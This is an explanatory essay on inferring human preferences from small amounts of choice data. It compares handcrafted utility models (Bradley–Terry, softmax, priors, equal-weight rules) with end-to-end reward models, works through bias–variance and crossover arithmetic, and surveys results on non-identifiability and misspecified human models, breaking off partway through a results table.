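# When handcrafted structure beats end-to-end learning in inferring human values from little data

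## What value inference is and where its assumptions come from

An assistant program might have to predict which of two written answers to a question a person will pick, based on only ten earlier choices of the same kind. Many explanations would fit those ten choices. The person may like short answers, or may like plain wording if the short answers were also the plainly worded ones, and two of the choices may have been careless. To make any prediction, the program needs assumptions that don't come from the ten choices.

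Value inference is the task of estimating a person's or group's preferences from evidence such as choices from a menu, comparisons between two items, demonstrations (the person performs the task), corrections (the person pushes a robot's arm onto a better path) or answers to direct questions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a designer can treat nearly all of these as choices, provided the designer specifies what else the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the act is evidence that they preferred the robot stopping there to it finishing. In such cases the designer has to guess the alternatives, and a wrong guess can make the inference wrong. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that also uses free-text statements to update the same preference weights that its structured questions update.

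Handcrafted structure means assumptions that a designer writes into a model before fitting it. End-to-end learning means training one flexible model, nowadays a neural network, to map raw inputs such as text or pixels directly to the final output. The model has to learn during training which intermediate properties matter. In several fields, small models with handcrafted structure have outperformed flexible models at predicting human choices from little data.

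### The basic model

Most structured models start from features, which are named, measurable properties of an option on which its value may depend. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the option's utility, the number that stands for how much the person values it:

u(A) = w₁ × f₁(A) + w₂ × f₂(A) + … + wₖ × fₖ(A)

The features f describe the option and the weights w describe the person. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) surveys the statistical models that economists build on this form.

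People do not always take the option with the higher utility, so the model also needs a choice rule, which turns utilities into probabilities. For two options the usual one is the Bradley–Terry rule, which economists call the binary logit model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between the options' utilities, and it is one half when the utilities are equal. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. They also collect many separate arguments for it. One assumes only that odds multiply, so a person who prefers A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, should prefer A to C at 6 to 1.

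The softmax rule extends this to any number of options:

P(A) = e^(β × u(A)) / (e^(β × u(A)) + e^(β × u(B)) + e^(β × u(C)) + …)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the option they value most. They pick at random when β is zero and almost always pick the best option when β is large. With two options and β = 1, softmax is the Bradley–Terry rule.

Suppose the assistant uses two features, length in hundreds of words and number of worked examples, and this person weights them at −0.5 and 0.8, respectively. Answer A has 200 words and one example, and answer B has 600 words and two examples.

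u(A) = −0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2

u(B) = −0.5 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = −1.4

The difference is 1.2, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that the person will pick A about 77% of the time. A third answer, C, has 300 words and two examples, which gives it a utility of 0.1. With C added, softmax with β = 1 gives C 51%, A 38% and B 11%. The ratio of A to B is still about 3.3 to 1. McFadden called this property "sometimes undesirable". If C were almost a copy of A, for example, one would expect it to take most of its share from A.

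Value inference does the calculation in reverse. The program starts with the ten choices and searches for the weights that make those choices most probable.

### Four places for structure

A designer can put assumptions into the features, the functional form, the account of human error, and the prior over people.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates what features do with the example of a person showing a robot how to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. If the robot already has a feature for horizontal distance from the laptop, one demonstration may be enough for it to infer what the person wants. If it has only the raw positions of its joints and the objects, the same demonstration could equally reflect a preference for upright cups or curved paths. An end-to-end model has to learn both the features and how to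 combine them from the demonstrations, so it needs many more of them, with more variety, to rule out the other explanations. But nobody can handcraft a feature for every property that matters, and a robot that lacks the relevant one will misread the person's guidance.

The functional form determines how the features combine. McFadden pointed out that the terms of a weighted sum may be non-linear functions of the data, and that enough of them can approximate any smooth utility. Adding the square of length to the assistant's list, for instance, lets the model represent someone who likes medium-length answers best. So a weighted sum is restrictive mostly because its list of terms is kept short. An end-to-end model instead learns the curves, thresholds and interactions from data. But Bobu and colleagues note that the choice of features limits which rewards a system can learn even when a neural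 network combines them.

Any model of choice also contains an account of human error, even if it is only the single number β. Softmax errors are random, but real errors are often systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A program can infer that the student underestimated the time, rather than overestimated it, if it models over-optimistic planning, but not if it assumes random errors. The end-to-end alternative is to train a neural network to reproduce the way the person plans, biases included. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated demonstrators moving around a grid. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural planner was less exact than a conventional one,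 and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

Value inference always needs some assumption about how people err, because choices alone cannot separate a person's values from their mistakes. The harm from a wrong assumption seems to depend on how it is wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model.

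The prior is what the model assumes about people before it has any data on this person. Suppose everyone either dislikes length, with the weights above, or likes it, with weights 0.2 and 0.8. Someone who dislikes length picks A over B with probability 0.77, and someone who likes it does so with probability 0.17. If the two groups are equally common, a single choice of A raises the probability that this person dislikes length from 50% to 82%. If nine people in ten like length, the same choice raises it only from 10% to 34%.

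Real priors are more detailed. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a prior to full preference profiles from a population. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so each answer from a new user also changes the predictions for criteria the program never asked about. The designer chooses the form of these correlations and estimates their sizes from the data. The simplest version has about 12,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers. The end-to-end system it was compared with was a language model with 8 billion parameters, which learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score. It had to learn the same correlations from one score at the end of each conversation.

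Many end-to-end systems fit a single score to everyone's comparisons instead of modeling each person. This is also a strong assumption about people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling does not recover a neutral human preference, because the score depends on how the comparisons are sampled and how it is fitted.

### Hybrids, and the choice rule that remains

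End-to-end learning from human comparisons is fairly recent. Earlier researchers had assumed that the reward was a linear function of hand-coded features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced this function with a neural network, which used no hand-engineered features for Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The network, called a reward model, learned to score behaviour so that its scores matched their answers, and a second network learned by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. In simulated robot tasks, the method nearly matched training on the true reward with 700 human answers. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 answers, were more mixed. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 answers, given in under an hour.

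Even this model kept some handcrafted parts. Christiano and colleagues assumed the Bradley–Terry rule and added a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because raters make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the right answer is.

The reward models that developers use to train language models have the same basic structure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the most common design, which adds a small linear layer to a language model to turn its final internal state into one score. The scores are then fitted to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry rule. As in the basic model, this is a weighted sum of features followed by a logit, but the features are now learned during training.

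The rule limits what such a model can learn, however large the network. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More generally, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when comparisons do not obey the rule, the ideal fit is the nearest set of probabilities that obeys it, with more weight on the pairs that come up more often. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that human preferences violate the rule's assumptions in practice, including transitivity.

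The contrast between handcrafted and end-to-end is therefore one of degree, with hybrid models in between. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) built one for almost exactly the opening case in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. A neural network learns a handful of base scoring functions from many users' comparisons. Each user's utility is a weighted sum of the base scores, and the Bradley–Terry rule relates that utility to choices. For a new user, the system only has to estimate a few weights, which it does from 10 to 20 answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) keeps this form but tracks how uncertain each user's weights are, instead of using a single estimate as earlier versions did. In Bobu and colleagues' approach, a person first teaches the robot each feature by guiding its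 arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, then teaches it the task.

### What it means for one model to beat another

Researchers fit a model to a training set of choices and judge it on a separate test set. When the data record the share of people who chose each option, a common score is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and observed shares. If the model predicts 0.77 and the observed share is 0.70, the squared gap is 0.0049. For single comparisons, researchers more often measure the percentage of pairs that the model ranks correctly.

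In the plainest sense, one method beats another if it predicts held-out choices with lower error. When people have limited patience for questions, the number a method needs to ask may matter more. Bose and colleagues report that their model needed 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer interactions than the system trained by reinforcement learning, though the users were simulated.

A model can also outperform others on transfer, meaning prediction in a setting, population or set of options that differs from the training data. Whether a test measures this depends on how researchers split the data. Bose and colleagues kept a fifth of the problems out of training entirely, and Shenfeld and colleagues tested on users and prompts that were both new. A random split of individual choices would have put the same users and prompts in both the training and test data.

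Finally, people often want a reward model in order to train or steer another system, and then the model should be judged by how that system behaves. After 15 comparisons each, the 28 volunteers whom Shenfeld and colleagues recruited preferred personalised answers to the default answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. A reward model's accuracy in predicting choices is an unreliable guide to such results. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model which ranks every pair correctly can still train a language model arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce, and that a far less accurate reward model can train it faster. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some scoring errors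 help, because scoring a mediocre answer too low can stop training from settling on it. The 2017 experiments gave a mild hint of this, since robots trained on a reward learned from 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward.

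## How assumptions reduce the data a model needs

The ten choices that the assistant learned from were partly luck. If the same person had answered ten other questions, or the same ten on another day, the program would have arrived at different weights and made different predictions. Statisticians split a model's expected error on new cases into three parts, and this kind of luck produces the middle one:

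expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose the person picks answer A over answer B 70% of the time. Three copies of the assistant, each fitted to a different set of ten choices, predict 65%, 80% and 86%. Their average is 77%, so the bias is 0.07 and its square is 0.0049. The variance is the average squared distance of the three predictions from their average, which is 0.0078. The noise is the average squared gap between 0.70 and the actual choice, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It would remain even if every copy predicted exactly 70%, because a single choice can only be A or B. The squared bias, variance and noise add up to about 0.223.

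Bias comes from patterns the model's form cannot express. An assistant whose model has no squared term for length, for example, stays wrong about someone who likes medium-length answers best, however much data it has on that person's choices. Variance comes from accidents in the training data, such as two careless choices that a model with many adjustable weights fits as if they reflected the person's tastes. Noise includes the person's inconsistency and anything else that affects the choice but is missing from the model's inputs. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives the example of people who value the same lottery differently when its presentation changes. A model whose only inputs are prizes and probabilities cannot predict this. Reducing this error requires measuring new variables, while a better theory can reduce bias.

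Liang also describes a measure called completeness, the share of avoidable error that a model removes. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25 on the pair above, and the best possible error is 0.21. The assistant's completeness is therefore (0.25 − 0.223) / (0.25 − 0.21), or about 68%.

### The crossover point

Handcrafted structure usually lowers variance at the price of some bias. Let b² be the structured model's squared bias, p the number of weights it has to fit, q the number the flexible model has to fit, n the number of observations, and s² the noise in one observation. In ordinary linear regression, each fitted weight adds s²/n to the average variance of the predictions. If the flexible model has no bias, then, leaving out the noise that both models face:

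structured error = b² + s² × p / n

flexible error = s² × q / n

The two learning curves meet where b² = s² × (q − p) / n, which gives the crossover point:

n* = s² × (q − p) / b²

As a hypothetical example, suppose the structured model has 22 weights and the flexible one has 3,000. Let s² be 0.2, roughly the noise in a choice that a person makes one way 72% of the time. Let b² be 0.01, which means the structured model's probabilities stay off by about ten percentage points however much data it gets. Then n* = 0.2 × (3,000 − 22) / 0.01, or about 59,600 observations. If a better theory halves b² to 0.005, n* doubles to about 119,100.

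| Observations | Structured, b² = 0.01 | Structured, b² = 0.005 | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0104 | 0.0054 | 0.0600 |
| 60,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0051 | 0.0100 |
| 120,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

By 10,000 observations the structured model has nearly stopped improving. Its number of weights has little effect on the crossover, which only moves to 58,000 observations with 100 weights instead of 22. So a designer with a moderate amount of data can add features without losing much accuracy. At 1,000 observations, an extra feature is worth adding if it lowers the squared bias by more than 0.0002.

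### Problems with the illustration

The weakest premise is that q, the number of weights, measures how much data a flexible model needs. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls parameter counting "a poor proxy for model complexity". One alternative is effective dimensionality:

effective dimensionality = sum of λ / (λ + α) over all directions in the space of weights

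Here λ measures how sharply the data determine the weights in one direction, and α is the strength of regularisation, a penalty or prior that pulls weights towards a default. With α = 1, a direction with λ = 100 counts as 0.99 of a parameter and one with λ = 0.01 counts as 0.01. Wilson cites experiments in which larger networks had fewer effective parameters after training than smaller ones. If the network with 3,000 weights behaved like a model with 300, the crossover in the illustration would fall from 59,600 observations to about 5,600.

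Pretraining can also reduce the data a model needs, because a network that starts from useful weights only has to learn corrections. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) first train a network on choices simulated from a psychological theory, then on real choices, so that the theory acts as a prior.

Wilson goes further and argues that designers don't need hard restrictions at all. He fitted three polynomials to data from three curves of varying complexity: one of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty that grew with the power of each term. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two at every amount of data. This is good evidence against ruling solutions out in advance, but much weaker evidence against making assumptions, since the growing penalty is itself an assumption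 that simple curves are more likely. Wilson notes that a prior that treats all powers alike fits real data badly when the degree is high.

The formula also assumes that the flexible model has no bias, but real flexible models have some. A network that gives each option a single score cannot represent the cyclic preferences described earlier, and regularisation makes predictions less accurate when it pulls them towards a default that is wrong. If the flexible model has squared bias c², the crossover becomes s² × (q − p) / (b² − c²). In the illustration, c² = 0.004 puts the crossover at about 99,300 observations. If c² is as large as b², the flexible model never becomes the more accurate one.

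Finally, the formula treats observations as independent, but answers from one person resemble each other. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If 600 people give 100 answers each and ρ is 0.05, their 60,000 answers provide about as much information about the population's average as 10,000 independent ones. The correction applies only roughly to a fitted model. The problem is worse when the goal is to predict one particular person, because one person will not answer 59,600 questions. A flexible model then has to use other people's data, which requires an assumption about how people resemble each other.

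### What theorists have proved

For one class of preference models, the p/n term in the formula has a proof behind it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied the basic model described earlier, with d known features and weights fitted to n independently sampled comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, and under mild conditions on the data, the fitted model satisfies:

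average squared error in utility differences ≤ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / n

The average is over the pairs in the data, and C does not depend on d or n. Ten times as many features therefore require about ten times as many comparisons. No method can improve on this rate in general without further assumptions.

But C can be large. It grows with the range of possible utilities, because when one option is almost certain to be chosen, the choice reveals little about how much better that option is. If the limit on an option's utility rises from 1 to 5, the number of comparisons required by the bound rises almost 900-fold. This is a worst case, and far fewer comparisons may be enough with real data.

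The result depends mainly on the assumption that the features are known and fixed. When a language model supplies them, d is the width of its last layer, which is 2,048 for Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights. But developers often train the rest of the network too, as Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The theorem leaves out the data needed to learn features, which a designer hopes to avoid collecting by handcrafting them. It also assumes that the same true weights underlie every comparison, whoever made it.

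A model can estimate rewards accurately on its data and still lead to bad decisions. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four options in which a program that picks the option with the highest estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it has. Estimates for options that the data barely cover are unreliable, so the highest one may be an overestimate. In this case, lowering the estimates for poorly covered options fixes the problem, and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

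A designer who expects only a few features to matter can get a lower error than d/n without knowing which ones. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) proved that if only k of the d weights are nonzero, the best achievable squared error is of order k × log(d/k) / n. With d = 2,048 and k = 92, the numerator falls from 2,048 to about 285, a sevenfold saving ignoring constants. Trying every set of k features would take far too long, but the paper also showed that penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values comes close to that rate, provided the features do not overlap too much.

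They then tried the penalty on people's comparisons of language-model answers. When they trained only the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the penalty raised accuracy by at least 3%. The fitted model used more of the features as the number of comparisons grew, from about 4.5% with 800 to 7.5% with 3,200. When they trained the whole network, the gain was 0.9%.

### Crude rules that beat fitted ones

Setting the weights in advance, rather than fitting them to data, is an even stronger assumption. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared human judges with two kinds of weighted sum. One used weights fitted by regression. The other put the predictors on a common scale, gave each the sign that common sense suggests, and weighted them equally. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The fitted weights were tested on cases not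 used to fit them.

| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time, although in the last row only 23 of the 111 students had usable ratings from the judges. Equal weights also beat regression in the two small samples but clearly lost to it in the large one. Dawes gives a rule of thumb that regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights. The psychiatric data had 78 per predictor and the grades data had 9. The faculty ratings were borderline, with about 18 per predictor in the half of the sample used for fitting, but equal weights easily beat regression there.

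Equal weights do so well partly because predictions are not very sensitive to the exact weights. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. A wrong sign does much more damage. Dawes and a colleague kept the signs of the weights but drew their sizes at random, and on average the resulting sums predicted about as well as linear models fitted to the judges' own ratings.

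Experts still had to choose the predictors, and people seem to be better at choosing predictors than at combining them. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did.

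These studies mostly predict outcomes rather than preferences, so they bear on value inference only by analogy. A dispute over police ammunition in Denver is a closer example. Policymakers named three things that mattered: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury, and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally and found a bullet that did better than the existing one on all three. The City Council accepted it.

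Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, treated equal weighting and regression as two ends of a single scale. In their model, each weight has a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with one half removed so that the weight keeps the sign the designer gave it. As the prior narrows, all the weights shrink, but the ratios between them approach one. Only the ratios matter for deciding which of two options is better, so an infinitely narrow prior amounts to counting the features in each option's favour. An infinitely wide prior gives ordinary regression, apart from the fixed signs.

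Parpart and colleagues tested this on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to compare simple rules with regression. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in all 20, whatever the size of the training set. They got the same result with a second model, in which the prior controls how far the program takes account of overlap between features. They also found that, in data on house prices, a rule that uses only the best feature that distinguishes two houses predicted better than regression with 20 training cases but worse with 100.

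When Parpart and colleagues supplied the signs in advance, regression did better than counting, but the simple rules regained their advantage when both methods had to learn the signs from data. Dawes's comparisons supplied the signs to the equal-weight rule but not to regression, so some of the rule's success may have come from knowing the signs rather than from ignoring the weights. This suggests fixing the direction of a feature's effect when it is obvious and letting the data adjust its size. When one extreme model does better with little data and the other with more, a model in between may beat both. But the designer still has to set the strength of the prior, usually by testing on held-out data, and that is harder with ten observed choices than with a thousand.

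### The bitter lesson

Many AI researchers would expect any advantage for handcrafted structure to be temporary. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives the best-known argument for this view, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so far more becomes available soon after a typical research project ends.
2. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.
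3. Built-in human knowledge helps at first, then reaches a plateau, and it complicates systems in ways that make extra computation harder to use.
4. So general methods win in the long run, and researchers should build in only the means of discovering knowledge.

The evidence comes from the history of AI. A program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and search combined with self-play achieved the same in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook methods that relied on hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

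The history is less one-sided than this suggests. In notes on the essay, Nielsen points out that the chess program Deep Blue combined search with about 8,000 features for judging positions, many based on expert knowledge. AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone, but Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He also objects that the essay's "ultimately" might mean five years or a hundred. However, he quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the lesson applies most where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Human values may well be such a domain, which would count against handcrafting them.

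A more specific reply is that cheaper computation does not increase n, the number of human observations. A Go program can turn computation into training data by playing itself repeatedly, because the rules determine who won. But no rule determines which of two answers a person prefers, so somebody has to ask. Bourgin and colleagues note that researchers have to recruit and pay participants, and need many for each problem because people differ so much. Yao and colleagues likewise treat the expense of human comparisons as a main obstacle in training language models.

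More computation can change how much data a flexible model needs to overtake a handcrafted one. Pretraining on large amounts of text uses computation to learn features, which reduces what the model has to learn from people's choices. Developers can also replace human raters with an AI model, whose answers get cheaper as computation does. But those answers are one model's guesses about what people want, so collecting more of them reduces variance without removing any bias they share.

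Human data is not always scarce, either. Bourgin and colleagues collected more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 choices between gambles, about four times the crossover in the illustration. The reply to Sutton is therefore fairly weak when the aim is to infer a large population's average preferences on a standard type of question, because one big survey can serve everyone. It is much stronger for a single person, a small group, or a question nobody has asked yet.

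## What choice data cannot settle without assumptions

Suppose someone turns down a bet on a fair coin that would win them $110 or lose them $100. How a program should advise them about other bets depends on why they refused. If losing $100 would hurt them more than winning $110 would please them, the program should respect the refusal. If they thought the coin would probably land on the losing side, the program should correct them. More data makes such refusals easier to predict, but some explanations of the refusal predict the same choices in every possible situation. Choosing between those explanations requires an assumption, so handcrafted structure is needed to supply one as well as to reduce variance.

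### Three explanations of one refusal

The person's utility may be curved, so that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. One such curve is u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.001x), where x is the change in their money. Winning $110 then raises utility by 0.1042 and losing $100 lowers it by 0.1052, so taking the bet is slightly worse than not betting.

Alternatively, the person may be loss averse and count each lost dollar 1.5 times as much as a gained one. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 150 = −20.

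The person may instead value all dollars equally but misjudge the coin, believing the losing side has a 60% chance. The bet then seems to have an expected value of 0.4 × 110 − 0.6 × 100 = −16 dollars, although its true expected value is 5 dollars.

A program that wants to serve the person's interests would give different advice in each case:

| Offer | Curved utility | Loss aversion | Misjudged probability |
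|---|---|---|---|
| Win $110 or lose $100 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Win $5,000 or lose $1,000 | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| A flip for $210 or nothing, instead of a sure $100 | Take the $100 | Take the flip | Take the flip |

With this curve, no prize can make up for a 50% chance of losing $1,000, because the loss lowers utility by 1.72 and no gain raises it by more than 1. Few people are that cautious, so curvature alone is probably a poor explanation, even though it fits the single refusal.

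More choices would separate these three models. Someone with the curved utility would refuse the $5,000 bet, and the other two would accept it. On the last offer, the loss-averse person would take the flip because they can't lose anything. The person who misjudges coins would take the sure $100 because they would value the flip at only 0.4 × $210 = $84.

Suppose the answers point to loss aversion. Losses may hurt this person 1.5 times as much as equal gains please them. Or a loss may hurt no more than an equal gain pleases them, but the person always overestimates beforehand how bad it will feel. Both explanations predict the same choice on every bet, but under the second the person would be better off accepting the original bet.

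Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) showed in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that choices may not reveal what makes people better off, even if people never make mistakes. Someone who picks candy over an apple might be happier if only the apple were available, because the candy creates an unpleasant temptation. Choices within each menu don't reveal how the menu itself affects the person. Letting the person choose between menus doesn't settle it either, since they may dislike admitting that they can't resist candy.

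### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made the problem general. Their first premise is that behaviour is the joint product of a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which is whatever process turns wants into actions, mistakes included:

p(R) = π

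R is the reward, p is the planner and π is the policy, which gives the action the person would take in each possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would provide no new information.

The second premise is that many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs that policy, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward. Some other ambiguities are milder. Doubling every reward leaves the person's preferences unchanged. If the person is known to act optimally, an observer can learn more by watching them in other environments, but this may not help when their rationality is unknown.

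One might hope to solve this by choosing the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Every pair that fits contains enough information to compute the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that limit:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs the policy.
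- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they in fact do, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Every slip is then something they wanted.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible pair of reward and planner from its opposite. The opposite pair reverses the sign of the reward and uses a fully anti-rational planner, which pursues the negative of whatever reward it receives. The two minus signs cancel, so every action stays the same. In the coin example, the opposite pair describes someone who wants to lose money but is so consistently bad at it that they accept and refuse the same bets. The two pairs have descriptions of nearly the same length, but a program that acted on the reversed reward would do the opposite of what the person actually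 wants.

The last premise is that a sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible pair would at best be about as simple as the absurd ones, and its opposite would be about as simple too.

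One objection is that "about as simple" may not be close enough. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a pair's probability, so a pair ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. However, which pair is shorter depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in some contrived language the sensible pair is just the symbol 0. But we would already have to know which pair is sensible to choose a language because it favours that pair.

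They conclude that inferring values requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't provide. End-to-end reward models also make such an assumption. The Bradley–Terry rule treats any systematic tendency as a preference and only random variation as error, so a neural network trained with it on this person's bets would learn that the refused bet is bad for them.

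### What happens when the assumption is wrong

A program's assumption about human error may be wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which wrong assumptions are harmless when data is unlimited. A program that assumes softmax choices will still infer a reward with the right best policy if the person makes every choice sometimes and the best choice most often. It will rank all policies correctly only if the person does follow softmax, though it can have the wrong value of β. A program that assumes people always act optimally tolerates neither kind of mismatch with how people actually choose.

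None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. Suppose the person's factor is 0.9, and their true reward includes a bonus of 9 for entering a room and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later. On entry the penalty counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two cancel and don't affect what the person does. A program that assumes a factor of 0.91 counts the penalty as 9.1, which leaves a net penalty of 0.1 for entering the room. If the bonus is 9,000 and the penalty 10,000, the net penalty is 100, which may outweigh everything else the person cares about.

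*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a follow-up by the same two researchers, measures the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly. Any mistake about the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5, which the researchers describe as very large. The same is true of a mistake about how actions change the environment.

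These are worst cases, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more optimistic about typical ones. Their own construction of a harmful bias changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the program happens to observe, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Their positive result assumes, roughly, that if raising the value of chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further never reverses that. Then:

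expected squared error in reward weights ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model of it

The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the weights. To test this on people, researchers had ten volunteers steer a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad. The volunteers often misjudged gravity and crashed too early. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the volunteers and used that policy as the demonstrator. The program started with a model of a near-optimal pilot, and its estimate of the reward improved as the researchers moved that model towards the imitated behaviour.

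Skalse and Abate object that this theory assumes a single best-fitting reward and measures error by the distance between weights. If all the weights are tiny, two rewards can have nearly equal weights and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

The two sets of results are compatible because the spacecraft experiment left only one number in the reward unknown, the pad's horizontal position. Skalse and Abate's worst cases need a wide range of possible rewards, and the two note that narrowing this range can rule out some of those cases. For example, if only one event earns a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. So handcrafted features may protect a program from errors in its model of the person, but only if those features can express the true reward. If a feature is missing, its influence can distort the weights on the other features.

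Simulations also suggest that a wrong model of someone's irrationality does more damage than the irrationality itself. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A program that assumes softmax choices concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

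### Learning the biases from data

An obvious alternative is to learn the planner as well as the reward. Shah and colleagues accepted that this is impossible without assumptions, so they tested two versions with different ones. In both, they assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption. In one version, they also assumed that the true rewards were known for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, and they learned the planner from those. In the other, they had no known rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they started with a neural planner trained to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

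The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. The simulated demonstrators included one unbiased and five biased ones: a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and two that put too much weight on immediate rewards. Each also had a noisy version that chose by softmax. The table shows how much reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

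| Method | Average of all 12 | Unbiased, no noise | Unbiased, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimal choices | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
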